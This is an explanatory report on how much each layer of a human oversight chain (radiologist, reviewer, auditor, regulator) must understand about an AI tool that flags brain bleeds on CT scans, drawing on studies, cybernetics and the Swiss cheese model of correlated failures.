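# How Much of an AI System Each Overseer Must Understand in a Layered Oversight Chain

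## Who oversees an AI system, and in what order

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and air traffic services use AI for decisions that can injure people or put them out of work, and technical safeguards do not remove every risk. The European Union's AI Act therefore requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. One person rarely does all the overseeing. A member of staff works with each output as it appears, a colleague checks the record later, an outsider may test the whole arrangement, and a public authority decides whether anyone may use the system. These people and bodies, ordered from nearest the outputs to furthest away, make up an oversight chain. Each place in the chain is a layer, with its own task, information and powers.

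### Monitoring plus intervention

Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked out a general description of such chains after a seminar in 2025. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, a fixed criterion or the law calls for action.

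Monitoring and intervention can fail separately. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information reaches the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would help in the circumstances. A doctor on the night shift may see that a tool is behaving oddly but have no power to switch it off for the whole hospital, while a manager with that power may never hear about the problem.

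Writers use "oversight" in conflicting ways. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes it as typically happening while the system is running. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) nearly reverse this by using "control" for operational measures before or during use, and "oversight" mainly for governance and for examination after the fact. Gaube and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover both uses, which suits a chain whose outer members mostly become involved after the event.

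### A tool that looks for bleeding

Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and doctors usually look for it with a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head, a series of X-ray cross-sections in which fresh blood appears bright. Several companies sell AI tools that search these scans for bleeds. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes one used since the end of 2020 by Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. The tool gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a bleed. If the score passes a threshold, a flag appears beside the scan in the radiologist's worklist, along with an image marking the suspected blood; otherwise nothing appears. The radiologist reads the scan and writes the report in both cases.

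Thirty Medica radiologists later re-read a random sample of 1,315 scans and found bleeds in 112. The tool had flagged 96 of these. The radiologists judged none of the 16 unflagged bleeds significant. Nine of the 16 were subarachnoid bleeds, which lie in the fluid-filled space around the brain, and the radiologists called eight of those nine small or tiny. The tool had also flagged 69 scans that contained no bleed, so about four flags in ten were wrong, often because the patient had moved or because a tumour or calcium deposit resembled blood. These results should be treated with caution because only one radiologist re-read each scan, and four of the paper's seven authors work for the company that makes the tool.

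### The four layers

The *operator*, here the radiologist on duty, works with the outputs as they appear and can override them. A *reviewer* belongs to the same organisation and checks operators' decisions, or the system's record, over many cases. In a hospital, the reviewers are a senior radiologist and a clinical safety officer. The safety officer watches for drift, which is a change in the tool's performance as patients, scanners or software change. An *auditor* is independent of the people who run the tool and tests both the tool and the controls around it. The *regulator*, here the public body responsible for medical devices, sets requirements and can investigate, impose penalties or stop the tool's use.

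The table draws on Gaube and colleagues' account of head CT for every layer except the auditor, which they do not list separately.

| Layer | What it sees | How soon | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: radiologist on duty | One patient's scan and history, and the flag or its absence | While reading the scan | Ignore or override the output, ask for a second opinion, alert the surgeons |
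| Reviewer: senior radiologist, clinical safety officer | Flag rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, re-read scans | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Restrict or suspend the tool, change local protocols, demand retraining |
| Auditor: outside examiner | Logs, hospital procedures, the tool's results on test scans | At an audit | Report findings and recommend changes |
| Regulator: medical device authority | Audit findings, notifications of harm, approval records | Periodically, and after serious incidents | Require retraining, impose sanctions, restrict or withdraw approval |

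Overseers are ordered by when they can change a decision. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes first-degree overseers, who help make the decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. The radiologist on duty is a first-degree overseer, and everyone later in the chain is second-degree. Second-degree oversight can also have layers. At Meta, for example, an Oversight Board hears appeals against content moderators' decisions.

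Overseers who come later in the order can have an advantage, because some failures are hard to see in a single case. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify forty heart recordings with the help of an AI tool whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned unprompted that the tool had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked about changes in the system. Classifying isolated recordings in a laboratory differs a good deal from working in a clinic, and a real tool might decline less steadily. Still, the result fits the researchers' suggestion that hospitals and developers, who can follow outputs across many patients, may be better placed to spot a malfunction than a doctor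 under time pressure.

### Three layers or four

The framework of Gaube and colleagues starts with a simpler division. The *task layer* contains the work itself: the search for a bleed, the AI tool, the clinicians who use it, and the protocols and computer systems around them. The surrounding *oversight layer* contains the people who watch that work, their instruments, and the organisation they answer to. One person can have roles in both layers. A radiologist who uses the tool to reach a diagnosis is part of the task layer, and also acts in the oversight layer when rejecting one of the tool's flags.

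The oversight layer then splits into at least three. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight looks for patterns over many cases and changes the tool or the way people work with it. *Compliance* oversight enforces regulations and contracts. All three follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening, and monitoring the effect. In real time, a radiologist notices that the tool has marked a calcium deposit as blood, considers what a wrong diagnosis would do to the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the draft report. At the systemic level, a safety officer sees wrong flags accumulating and weighs the harm of overtreatment, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. Intervening can also mean reporting a problem, and operators who repeatedly encounter a fault they cannot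 repair are supposed to report it to a layer that can.

Operators, reviewers and regulators correspond roughly to the framework's real-time, systemic and compliance layers, but the auditor has no counterpart. The framework instead describes auditing as a task for senior radiologists, a product of the systemic layer and a skill of compliance staff. The compliance layer also groups regulators with compliance officers, who may work for the hospital they check. This grouping is useful for listing who enforces rules, but less helpful for working out who would notice a failure. A hospital's own compliance officer depends largely on the hospital's records, while an outside auditor can bring new test scans.

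Sorting overseers by timing also causes some trouble. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their head CT example it relies on scheduled audits and incident notifications, which is more realistic for a regulator. A senior radiologist who re-reads individual scans a few days later is neither working in real time nor looking at aggregates, but counts as a reviewer in the four-layer chain.

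### One wrong output on its way through the chain

An elderly patient might arrive at night after a fall, with a strip of fresh blood three millimetres thick along the tentorium, a fold of membrane towards the back of the brain. Missing such a bleed is a common error. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial AI tool with trainee radiologists at Geneva University Hospitals on 2,153 emergency scans. The tool missed 53 of 331 bleeds. Nineteen of the 53 were fresh bleeds two to five millimetres thick beneath the brain's outer membrane, mostly along the tentorium or a similar fold between the two halves of the brain. The trainees missed 12 bleeds, two of which were thin strips along the tentorium.

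In the invented case, the tool's score stays below the threshold, so it doesn't flag the scan. The radiologist could still notice the bright strip, or decide that an elderly patient who has fallen deserves a second look regardless of the tool's output. But the strip is thin, other scans are waiting, and the radiologist reports no bleed.

A senior radiologist who re-read the scan might well see the blood, but Medica sampled only about one in twenty eligible scans for re-reading. The clinical safety officer works mostly from totals, which count this case as agreement because neither the tool nor the radiologist reported anything. The officer could notice a problem only from a pattern across cases, such as a run of patients who return with bleeds after a clear scan, or a drop in the number of flags after a software update.

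The outside auditor will probably never see this patient's case, but could run the tool on scans with known bleeds and sort the results by type. A breakdown of this kind in Geneva showed that the tool flagged 98% of scans with several types of bleeding, but 59% of those where the only bleed was beneath the outer membrane. Laux remarks that the auditor of a hospital's AI system may need advanced statistics instead of a full medical education. An auditor without that education has to rely on someone else for the correct diagnoses. If these come from the hospital's own reports, the test will count this patient's scan as a healthy one that the tool got right.

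The regulator learns of the case only if the patient gets worse, someone connects the harm with the tool, and the hospital reports it. It could then notice the same kind of bleed in reports from several hospitals that use the same product, a pattern no single hospital can see. It could also find that no rule was broken. The Geneva tool flagged 84% of bleeds overall, and a tool can perform as its approval allows while still falling short on thin bleeds.

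### Misses, false alarms and silent failures

A *miss* occurs when an overseer has the chance to catch a failure of the system but does not. Radiologists also say that a tool "missed" a bleed, but this report calls that a failure of the system and uses "miss" only for the overseer's mistake. A *false alarm* occurs when an overseer treats a correct output as a failure. If the tool marks a real bleed and the radiologist dismisses it as a blur from movement, the radiologist has raised a false alarm, which can hurt the patient as badly as a miss. A safety officer who suspends a sound tool after a chance run of errors has also raised a false alarm.

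Missed errors and false alarms trade off against each other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate an overseer's sensitivity (how well they can detect errors) from their response bias (how readily they report an error on given evidence). A radiologist who only grows more suspicious of the tool will miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms, and reducing both requires greater sensitivity.

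A *silent failure* is a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no warning. A mistaken flag is not silent, since it directs the radiologist to a spot they can check. But when the system misses a bleed, the missing flag looks exactly like the correct result for a healthy head. In the Medica sample, 1,134 of the 1,150 unflagged scans (nearly 99%) had no bleed, so radiologists learn from experience to assume that an unflagged scan is safe.

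Silent failures are also hard to count. The Geneva trainees overlooked 12 bleeds, and the tool flagged six of them. A senior radiologist found the other six, which both the trainees and the tool had missed. The trainees could not see the tool's results, so the comparison does not show whether its flags would have helped them. The comparison also used the senior radiologist's report as the correct answer, so a bleed that the trainees, the tool and the senior radiologist all missed would not be counted.

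A larger study from Stockholm has the same gap. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, compared three tools with two successive human readings of 3,902 scans. The first radiologist missed 24 of the 176 confirmed bleeds. The second, reading within a few days, found 16 of those 24, and the last eight were found only because at least one tool had flagged them. Nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had called clear, so the results count any scan among them with a bleed as clear.

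### How much each layer has to understand

Getting everyone in the chain to understand everything would be a very expensive remedy, and it may be impossible. Radiologists would have to learn how the tool's developers trained it and how to test it statistically, and the regulator's staff would have to learn to read head scans. Gaube and colleagues note that explanations of a system's outputs do not guarantee real understanding, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI components interact.

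The less demanding option is to divide the knowledge, so that the radiologist knows what blood looks like on a scan, the safety officer follows trends, the auditor knows how to test and the regulator knows the rules. The risk is a failure that falls outside all of these specialities. Manheim and Homewood point out that people who review events overlook mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding that a given type of failure requires. More review helps only with fallibility. A rested radiologist may find the thin bleed that a tired one missed. But if a software update has changed how the tool handles images from one model of scanner, and nobody in the chain knows this can happen, rereading the same scans may correct a few diagnoses but leave the cause in place. This leaves open how little each layer can know before there is some kind of failure that none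 of them would recognise.

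## What it means for an overseer to understand an AI system

A radiologist, a clinical safety officer and a software engineer could all truthfully say they understand the tool that looks for bleeds, and mean different things. The radiologist can check its answers, the safety officer knows its track record, and the engineer knows how it works. How much each layer must understand depends on which of these kinds of knowledge its job requires.

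### Five kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of the *task* means knowing what a right answer looks like. A radiologist, for example, can usually tell fresh blood from calcium without the tool's help. Someone who can't do this has to get the correct answer from another person.

Knowledge of *behaviour* means knowing how often the tool fails and on which cases. The Geneva tool, for example, did much worse on scans where the only bleed lay beneath the brain's outer membrane. A doctor who knows this has good reason to look longer at that area, even without knowing why the tool does worse there. This knowledge goes out of date as the tool's performance drifts.

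Knowledge of *mechanism* is knowledge of how the tool produces its outputs. It includes knowing that when Medica's tool doesn't flag a scan, the score may be near zero or just below the threshold. An engineer would also know which scans the developers trained the tool on and which image features raise the score.

Knowledge of *context* concerns how a particular hospital uses the tool. A missed bleed does less harm in a hospital where radiologists read every scan promptly than in one where a busy night shift leaves unflagged scans until morning. The software is the same in both hospitals, so no test of the software alone would reveal the difference.

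Understanding the *other layers* means knowing what they check and what they tend to miss. A radiologist who thinks a colleague re-reads every scan may settle a doubtful case faster than one who knows the colleague re-reads one in twenty.

### Knowing enough to act

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. The overseer must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An exhausted radiologist may lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on the number of scans read may lack fitting intentions.

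*Epistemic access* is the condition that concerns understanding. Sterz and colleagues define it as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist, what each would do and which result would be best. Much of this knowledge is not about the AI system's internals. Overseers can be unsure or ignorant about parts of the situation and still have epistemic access, provided they know enough to achieve their objectives.

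The same person can know enough for one intervention and too little for another. A radiologist who recognises calcium on a scan can safely override an AI tool that wrongly flags it. To decide whether the hospital should switch the tool off, the radiologist would need to know its error rates and have some idea of how the department would cope without it.

Sterz and colleagues reasonably leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, because different settings require different amounts of knowledge. A hospital therefore can't use the definition to work out whether its radiologists know enough, and has to check whether they catch errors. Sterz and colleagues are more specific about responsibility, holding that an overseer who lacks epistemic access to a risk is not morally responsible for reducing it. If a hospital names a radiologist as overseer but never tells her about a faulty software update, she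 is not responsible for reducing the risk it creates, and her role is mostly nominal.

In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that information be available, detected and correctly interpreted, and any one of these preconditions can fail on its own. Suppose an update lowers the tool's scores on scans from one model of scanner, which produces a tenth of the hospital's scans. The radiologist's worklist shows flags but no scores, so the information is not available there. The safety officer receives monthly totals, but if the tool used to flag 12% of all scans and now flags 6% of those from the affected scanner, the overall rate falls from 12% to 11.4%, which is easy to overlook. An officer who notices the drop must still interpret it, since it could also mean that fewer patients had bleeds that month.

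These problems need different remedies. A radiology course would not give anyone the missing scores, and a breakdown by scanner would do little to help an officer who assumed that every drop in flags was good news.

### The argument for a model of the whole system

One could object that dividing knowledge in this way is inherently unsafe, because an overseer must be able to predict a system to control it, and predicting it takes a model of the whole. Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, seem to support this. Both concern a "regulator", meaning anything that keeps a system's outcomes within bounds, such as a thermostat. "Controller" is a clearer word, because "regulator" can also mean a public authority.

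The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented the first result, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He pictured control as a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response open to the controller, and each cell contains the outcome of that combination. The controller sees the disturbance, picks one response, and tries to keep the range of outcomes small. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so one response never has the same result for two different disturbances. To get the same outcome again, the controller must therefore move to a new column with every new row, and sooner or later it runs out of columns. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r/c*. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. In logarithms, with V for variety, the law reads:

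V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Suppose the bleed-detection tool can deteriorate for six reasons, each needing a different repair, and the hospital's engineer knows only two of the repairs. Each repair fixes at most one of the faults, so the engineer will be unable to fix at least four of the six. In this job, not knowing how the tool works strictly limits how many faults the engineer can repair.

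The radiologist, by contrast, can correct the diagnosis in all six cases by reading the scan carefully, whatever the tool indicates. This one response has the same good outcome in every row, which violates the law's central assumption. Ashby allowed for such cases by lowering the minimum by log *k* when an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving more or moving less.

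Ashby also considered controllers much smaller than the system they face. They can add capacity, accept lower standards, or discover that the disturbances are less varied than they look. Knowing how an AI system behaves often helps an overseer in the third way. A radiologist who learns that the Geneva tool can miss thin strips of blood beneath the outer membrane is prepared for over a third of the bleeds it missed.

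For the second result, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, assumed a set of system events with stable frequencies, a set of possible responses, and a fixed outcome for each combination of event and response. They called control successful when it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

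The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal controller sometimes answered one event with either of two responses that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by using one response more often and the other less, in whichever direction made the outcome frequencies more uneven. The controller would then not be optimal. So all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest without changing the outcomes. The simplest optimal controller therefore has exactly one response for each event, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model.

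A model of this kind can be very simple. It could be a sheet of instructions for the radiologist to confirm a flag on blood, dismiss a flag on calcium and report any bleed the tool had not flagged. The radiologist would need to know the task to follow them, but nothing about the network. Predictable outcomes can also be bad. If a hospital reported every scan as clear, its outcomes would have zero entropy.

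Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a more complicated controller could be just as successful without being a model of the system it controls. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper does not strictly prove the claim in its title. Their replacement theorem covers every controller that can keep a system within acceptable states from some starting point. An observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them, but those beliefs are partly a product of the observer's interpretation, and the model may be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects that the original theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

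Even if we grant the premises, neither result requires the controller to be one person. If the whole oversight chain is the controller, someone in the chain has to provide the specific response that each failure calls for. Several people can share this work, as long as news of each failure reaches the person who knows what to do. Ashby's law applies to this communication too, because the capacity of the channel that informs a controller limits how well it can control.

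The objection still has some force for new failures. Both theorems take the list of possible disturbances as given, but overseers also have to worry about failures that nobody has listed. Someone who understands the system broadly may be more likely to think of these, though that is an empirical claim that neither theorem settles.

### Does seeing inside a model help people catch its errors?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran an early, careful test of the intuition in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. In the New York version, the formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom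 apartment with three bathrooms.

In the first experiment, people who saw a formula with two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

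The formula was useful only to the researchers, who could see that it overvalued bathrooms and so predict which apartment the model would misprice. The participants, who priced one apartment after another, were better off without it. They were laypeople using a very simple model, so radiologists might do better. Still, the result suggests that knowing a model's internals is more useful to someone designing tests, such as a developer or an auditor, than to an operator with a queue of cases.

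A language model can now write a fluent explanation of each prediction, which is easier to read than a formula. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge twenty cases each, either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Three of the four groups also saw explanations, which were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw none, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance on explained predictions appeared to come from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers compared the explanations with ones written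 by newer models and expect similar results, but they have not tested the newer explanations on people.

A much smaller experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Its 27 participants answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the AI was wrong and went from 64.81% to 62.04% when the AI was right. With only 206 pairs of answers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

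*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in medicine on automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. It reports that explanations do not consistently reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

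This last finding may explain why explanations do help some people. In a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants found the AI's errors by comparing its explanation with the evidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two results consistent with this. In one, longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other, explanations improved people's decisions about what to delegate when the explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from a person's own. An explanation seems to be most useful to readers who can compare it with something else, such as the evidence or their own reasoning.

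The image that accompanies a flag in Medica's tool meets this condition because it marks a spot that the radiologist can examine. But when the tool misses a bleed, it produces no flag and no image, so explanations of this kind are missing for the failures that are hardest to notice.

An overseer can also reject an AI's wrong answer without knowing enough about the task to find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement should matter most. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestions adopted them 61% of the time. Those who rejected them gave the correct answer in only 28.9% of cases.

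### The engineer and the radiologist

Suppose a hospital appoints an engineer and a radiologist to oversee its bleed-detection tool. The engineer knows the tool's neural network thoroughly but cannot read a head scan, while the radiologist reads scans expertly but knows nothing about the network. Both can see the tool's outputs.

When the tool fails to flag a thin strip of blood, the engineer sees only a low score like hundreds of others that day, while the radiologist has a fair chance of seeing the blood. Similarly, when the tool flags a calcium deposit, the engineer can find out which part of the image raised the score, but not that it shows calcium.

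Next, a software update lowers the scores on scans from one model of scanner. The radiologist corrects several of the tool's diagnoses, but each error looks like the sort the tool has always made. The engineer can find the drop by comparing each scanner's scores before and after the update. But the drop could also mean that the patients had fewer bleeds. To show that the tool has become worse, the engineer needs correct diagnoses, which have to come from the radiologist.

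A third failure is harder for both to detect. Surgeons sometimes put a drain into the skull of a patient with a bleed, and the drain shows up on later scans. If many of the training scans with bleeds also contained drains, the network may have learned to raise the score when it detects a drain. It would then do well on patients already in treatment and worse on new arrivals. The radiologist, who sees mostly correct flags, has little reason for suspicion. The engineer may discover that a bright line inside the skull raises the score, but could easily mistake the line for a sign of bleeding. The radiologist would recognise the drain at once if the engineer showed them that image, but neither has an obvious reason to ask the other.

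Finally, the night shift starts leaving unflagged scans until morning. The tool misses a patient's bleed, and the patient waits six hours for a diagnosis. Knowing about networks or radiology is not enough to detect this problem, because the change is in the department's routine. The engineer tolerates a few missed bleeds because they assume a radiologist promptly reads every scan, flagged or not. The radiologist sees no harm in letting unflagged scans wait, assuming the engineer would raise the alarm if the tool were missing bleeds. Telling each of them what the other actually checks would take much less work than teaching the engineer radiology.

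## Why several layers can miss the same failure

Organisations usually add another check where a mistake would be serious. Airliners carry spare hydraulic systems, and hospitals ask a second doctor to read some scans. Each check is imperfect, but a failure does harm only if it gets past all of them. An extra layer adds less protection if it tends to miss the same failures as the existing layers.

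### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model, the best-known picture of layered protection. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and the holes are the barrier's weaknesses. The holes open and close over time. Harm occurs when holes in every slice line up and the hazard passes through.

Some holes are *active failures*, unsafe acts by the people doing the work, such as a tired radiologist overlooking a bleed. Others come from *latent conditions*, weaknesses that earlier decisions built into the organisation and that may lie dormant for years. For example, a hospital's contract may not require the supplier of its bleed-detection tool to announce software updates. A single latent condition can open holes in several slices. If the supplier doesn't announce an update, the radiologist, the safety officer and the auditor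 will all still assume that the tool is unchanged.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts how the Swiss cheese model took more than a decade to reach its familiar form. Reason, who had studied medicine for two years, compared latent conditions to pathogens that are in the body before an illness begins. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, contributed his industry's idea of defence in depth, and the two sketched the first version on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later suggested the cheese image, and Reason used it in a simplified diagram for doctors in 2000.

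People who use the Swiss cheese diagram don't agree on what it means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed volunteers at a health care conference and on related websites, and analysed the answers of 85 who said they knew the model very or quite well. On average, 15.3 of their 23 answers matched Perneger's reading of the diagram, compared with 11.5 expected from random answers. Only 31% recognised an active error as one of the holes. While 89% thought plugging a hole would make health care safer, only 32% thought adding a slice would. Perneger had not validated the questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, two safety officers who cite the model could have different ideas about what another layer would achieve.

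### Leveson's and Dekker's objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, regards Reason's Swiss cheese model as a new version of H. W. Heinrich's domino model from 1931. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes, in which a person's background leads to a personal fault, then to an unsafe act, an accident and an injury. Leveson argues that both models reduce an accident to a chain of events and put too much emphasis on human error. She also objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent.

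The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks the model presents an organisation as a static collection of separate parts. Managers who think this way may perfect each part and neglect how the parts affect one another. Dekker also doubts the value of tracing an accident back to its causes, because the past does not fully determine the future.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that both critics overlook the difference between sufficient and necessary causes. A falling domino is a sufficient cause, since the next domino has to fall too. A failed barrier is only a necessary cause. The accident would not have happened if the barrier had held, but its failure doesn't make the next barrier fail, and the next one will normally hold. Investigators who look for necessary causes want to know what would have prevented this accident, because the same change may prevent similar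 ones. They are not trying to predict the future. Hopkins adds that Reason traced front-line errors back to the organisation, and that Reason's model allows for accidents without any front-line error, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Hopkins is persuasive about the dominoes, though hardly neutral, as he wrote the essay for a volume in Reason's honour. He is less helpful on independence. He concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this is not the model's fault. That may be fair to Reason, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether another layer is worth paying for.

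Larouzee and Le Coze also defend the model, pointing out that its critics concentrate on the simplified diagram of 2000 and neglect earlier versions, one of which has an arrow directly from management decisions to the barriers. They value the diagram mainly as a picture that people from different professions can share, and they accept that it has analytical limits. Reason said that no crucial experiment could refute the model and that he never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Calculating how often the holes line up requires some probability theory.

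### Parallel checks and serial chains

Suppose two radiologists read the same scans, and each catches 70% of a tool's wrong outputs. These are *parallel checks*, because only one radiologist needs to catch a failure. If they miss failures independently, 9% of failures (0.3 × 0.3) get past both, so together they catch 91%. With a third independent radiologist who also catches 70%, only 2.7% get past all three, and the group catches 97.3%.

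These figures assume that everyone reads every scan. Medica's radiologists re-read only about one eligible scan in twenty. At that rate the second radiologist would see a twentieth of the first one's misses and catch 70% of those, or about one in a hundred of all wrong outputs. Together they would catch 71% of wrong outputs instead of 91%. Re-reading a sample can show how often radiologists make mistakes, but it corrects very few of them.

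Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If three radiologists each independently reject 5% of the tool's correct outputs, and one objection is enough to overturn an output, together they will overturn 14.3% of the correct ones.

In a *serial chain*, each layer relies on the one before it, so the chain works only if every link does. For example, an auditor may test the tool against the hospital's own diagnoses, and the regulator may then rely on the auditor's report. Suppose the diagnoses are good enough in 90% of audits, the auditor tests the tool properly in 90%, and the regulator draws the right conclusion in 90%. If these links fail independently, the chain works in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases. A fourth link that also works 90% of the time would lower this to 65.6%.

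An organisation chart may not show whether a hospital's checks are serial or parallel. A regulator who tests the tool directly provides a parallel check on the auditor, while one who only reads the auditor's report is another link in a serial chain. Failures that coincide make a serial chain more reliable but parallel checks less useful. If all three links always failed in the same audits, the serial chain would work 90% of the time, compared with 72.9% if they failed independently. But the second and third of three radiologists would add nothing if all three always missed the same bleeds.

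### Spare parts that fail together

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that engineers have relied on this kind of multiplication for decades. American regulators want evidence that a critical aircraft system will fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no laboratory can run a test for that long. But if each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing, engineers can multiply to estimate a 0.00000001 chance that both fail, without further testing.

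The result depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted once the aircraft descended out of the ash. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software generated a number too large to handle. An identical backup computer shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second, and the rocket broke up.

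Parts that look separate can also fail together because the same people worked on them. On one Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same maintenance staff serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each, which led to more than one engine failing. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. An oversight chain has a similar weakness if one senior radiologist trains the operators, re-reads their scans and supplies the auditor with the correct diagnoses. Any type of bleed that she doesn't recognise is likely to get past all three layers.

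Downer notes that people may also try less hard when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. But even checkers who work hard and never communicate can miss the same mistake.

### Why separate checkers miss the same things

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied this problem for computer programs. Engineers sometimes have several teams write separate versions of a program, hoping that a mistake in one won't appear in the others. The same mathematics applies to people or AI systems that check outputs.

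Some failures are harder to spot than others. Let *m(x)* be the chance that a checker, picked at random from a group with similar training, misses failure *x*. Two such checkers who work separately both miss *x* with chance *m(x)*². The chance that both miss a typical failure is therefore the average of *m*² over all failures. For any quantity, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

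P(both miss) = (mean of *m*)² + variance of *m*

Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term. This is correct only when the variance is zero, meaning that every failure is equally hard to spot. Otherwise, the two checkers fail together more often than this product, even though neither has influenced the other, because a failure the first checker missed is probably one of the harder ones, and the second checker is more likely than usual to miss it too.

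In an invented example, a tool produces 100 wrong outputs. A checker misses each of the 75 ordinary ones with chance 0.1 and each of the 25 involving thin strips of blood with chance 0.9. The mean miss rate is 0.3, as it was for the radiologists above. Two checkers both miss 21 outputs on average, compared with the nine predicted by multiplying their mean miss rates. The difference arises because the variance in miss rate across outputs adds 0.12 to the 0.09 from multiplication. With a third checker of the same kind, all three still miss about 18, compared with a prediction of 2.7.

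| Who checks | Ordinary failures missed by all (of 75) | Thin bleeds missed by all (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Two similar checkers | 0.75 | 20.25 | 21 |
| Three similar checkers | 0.08 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| Two checkers with different knowledge | 2.75 | 2.25 | 5 |

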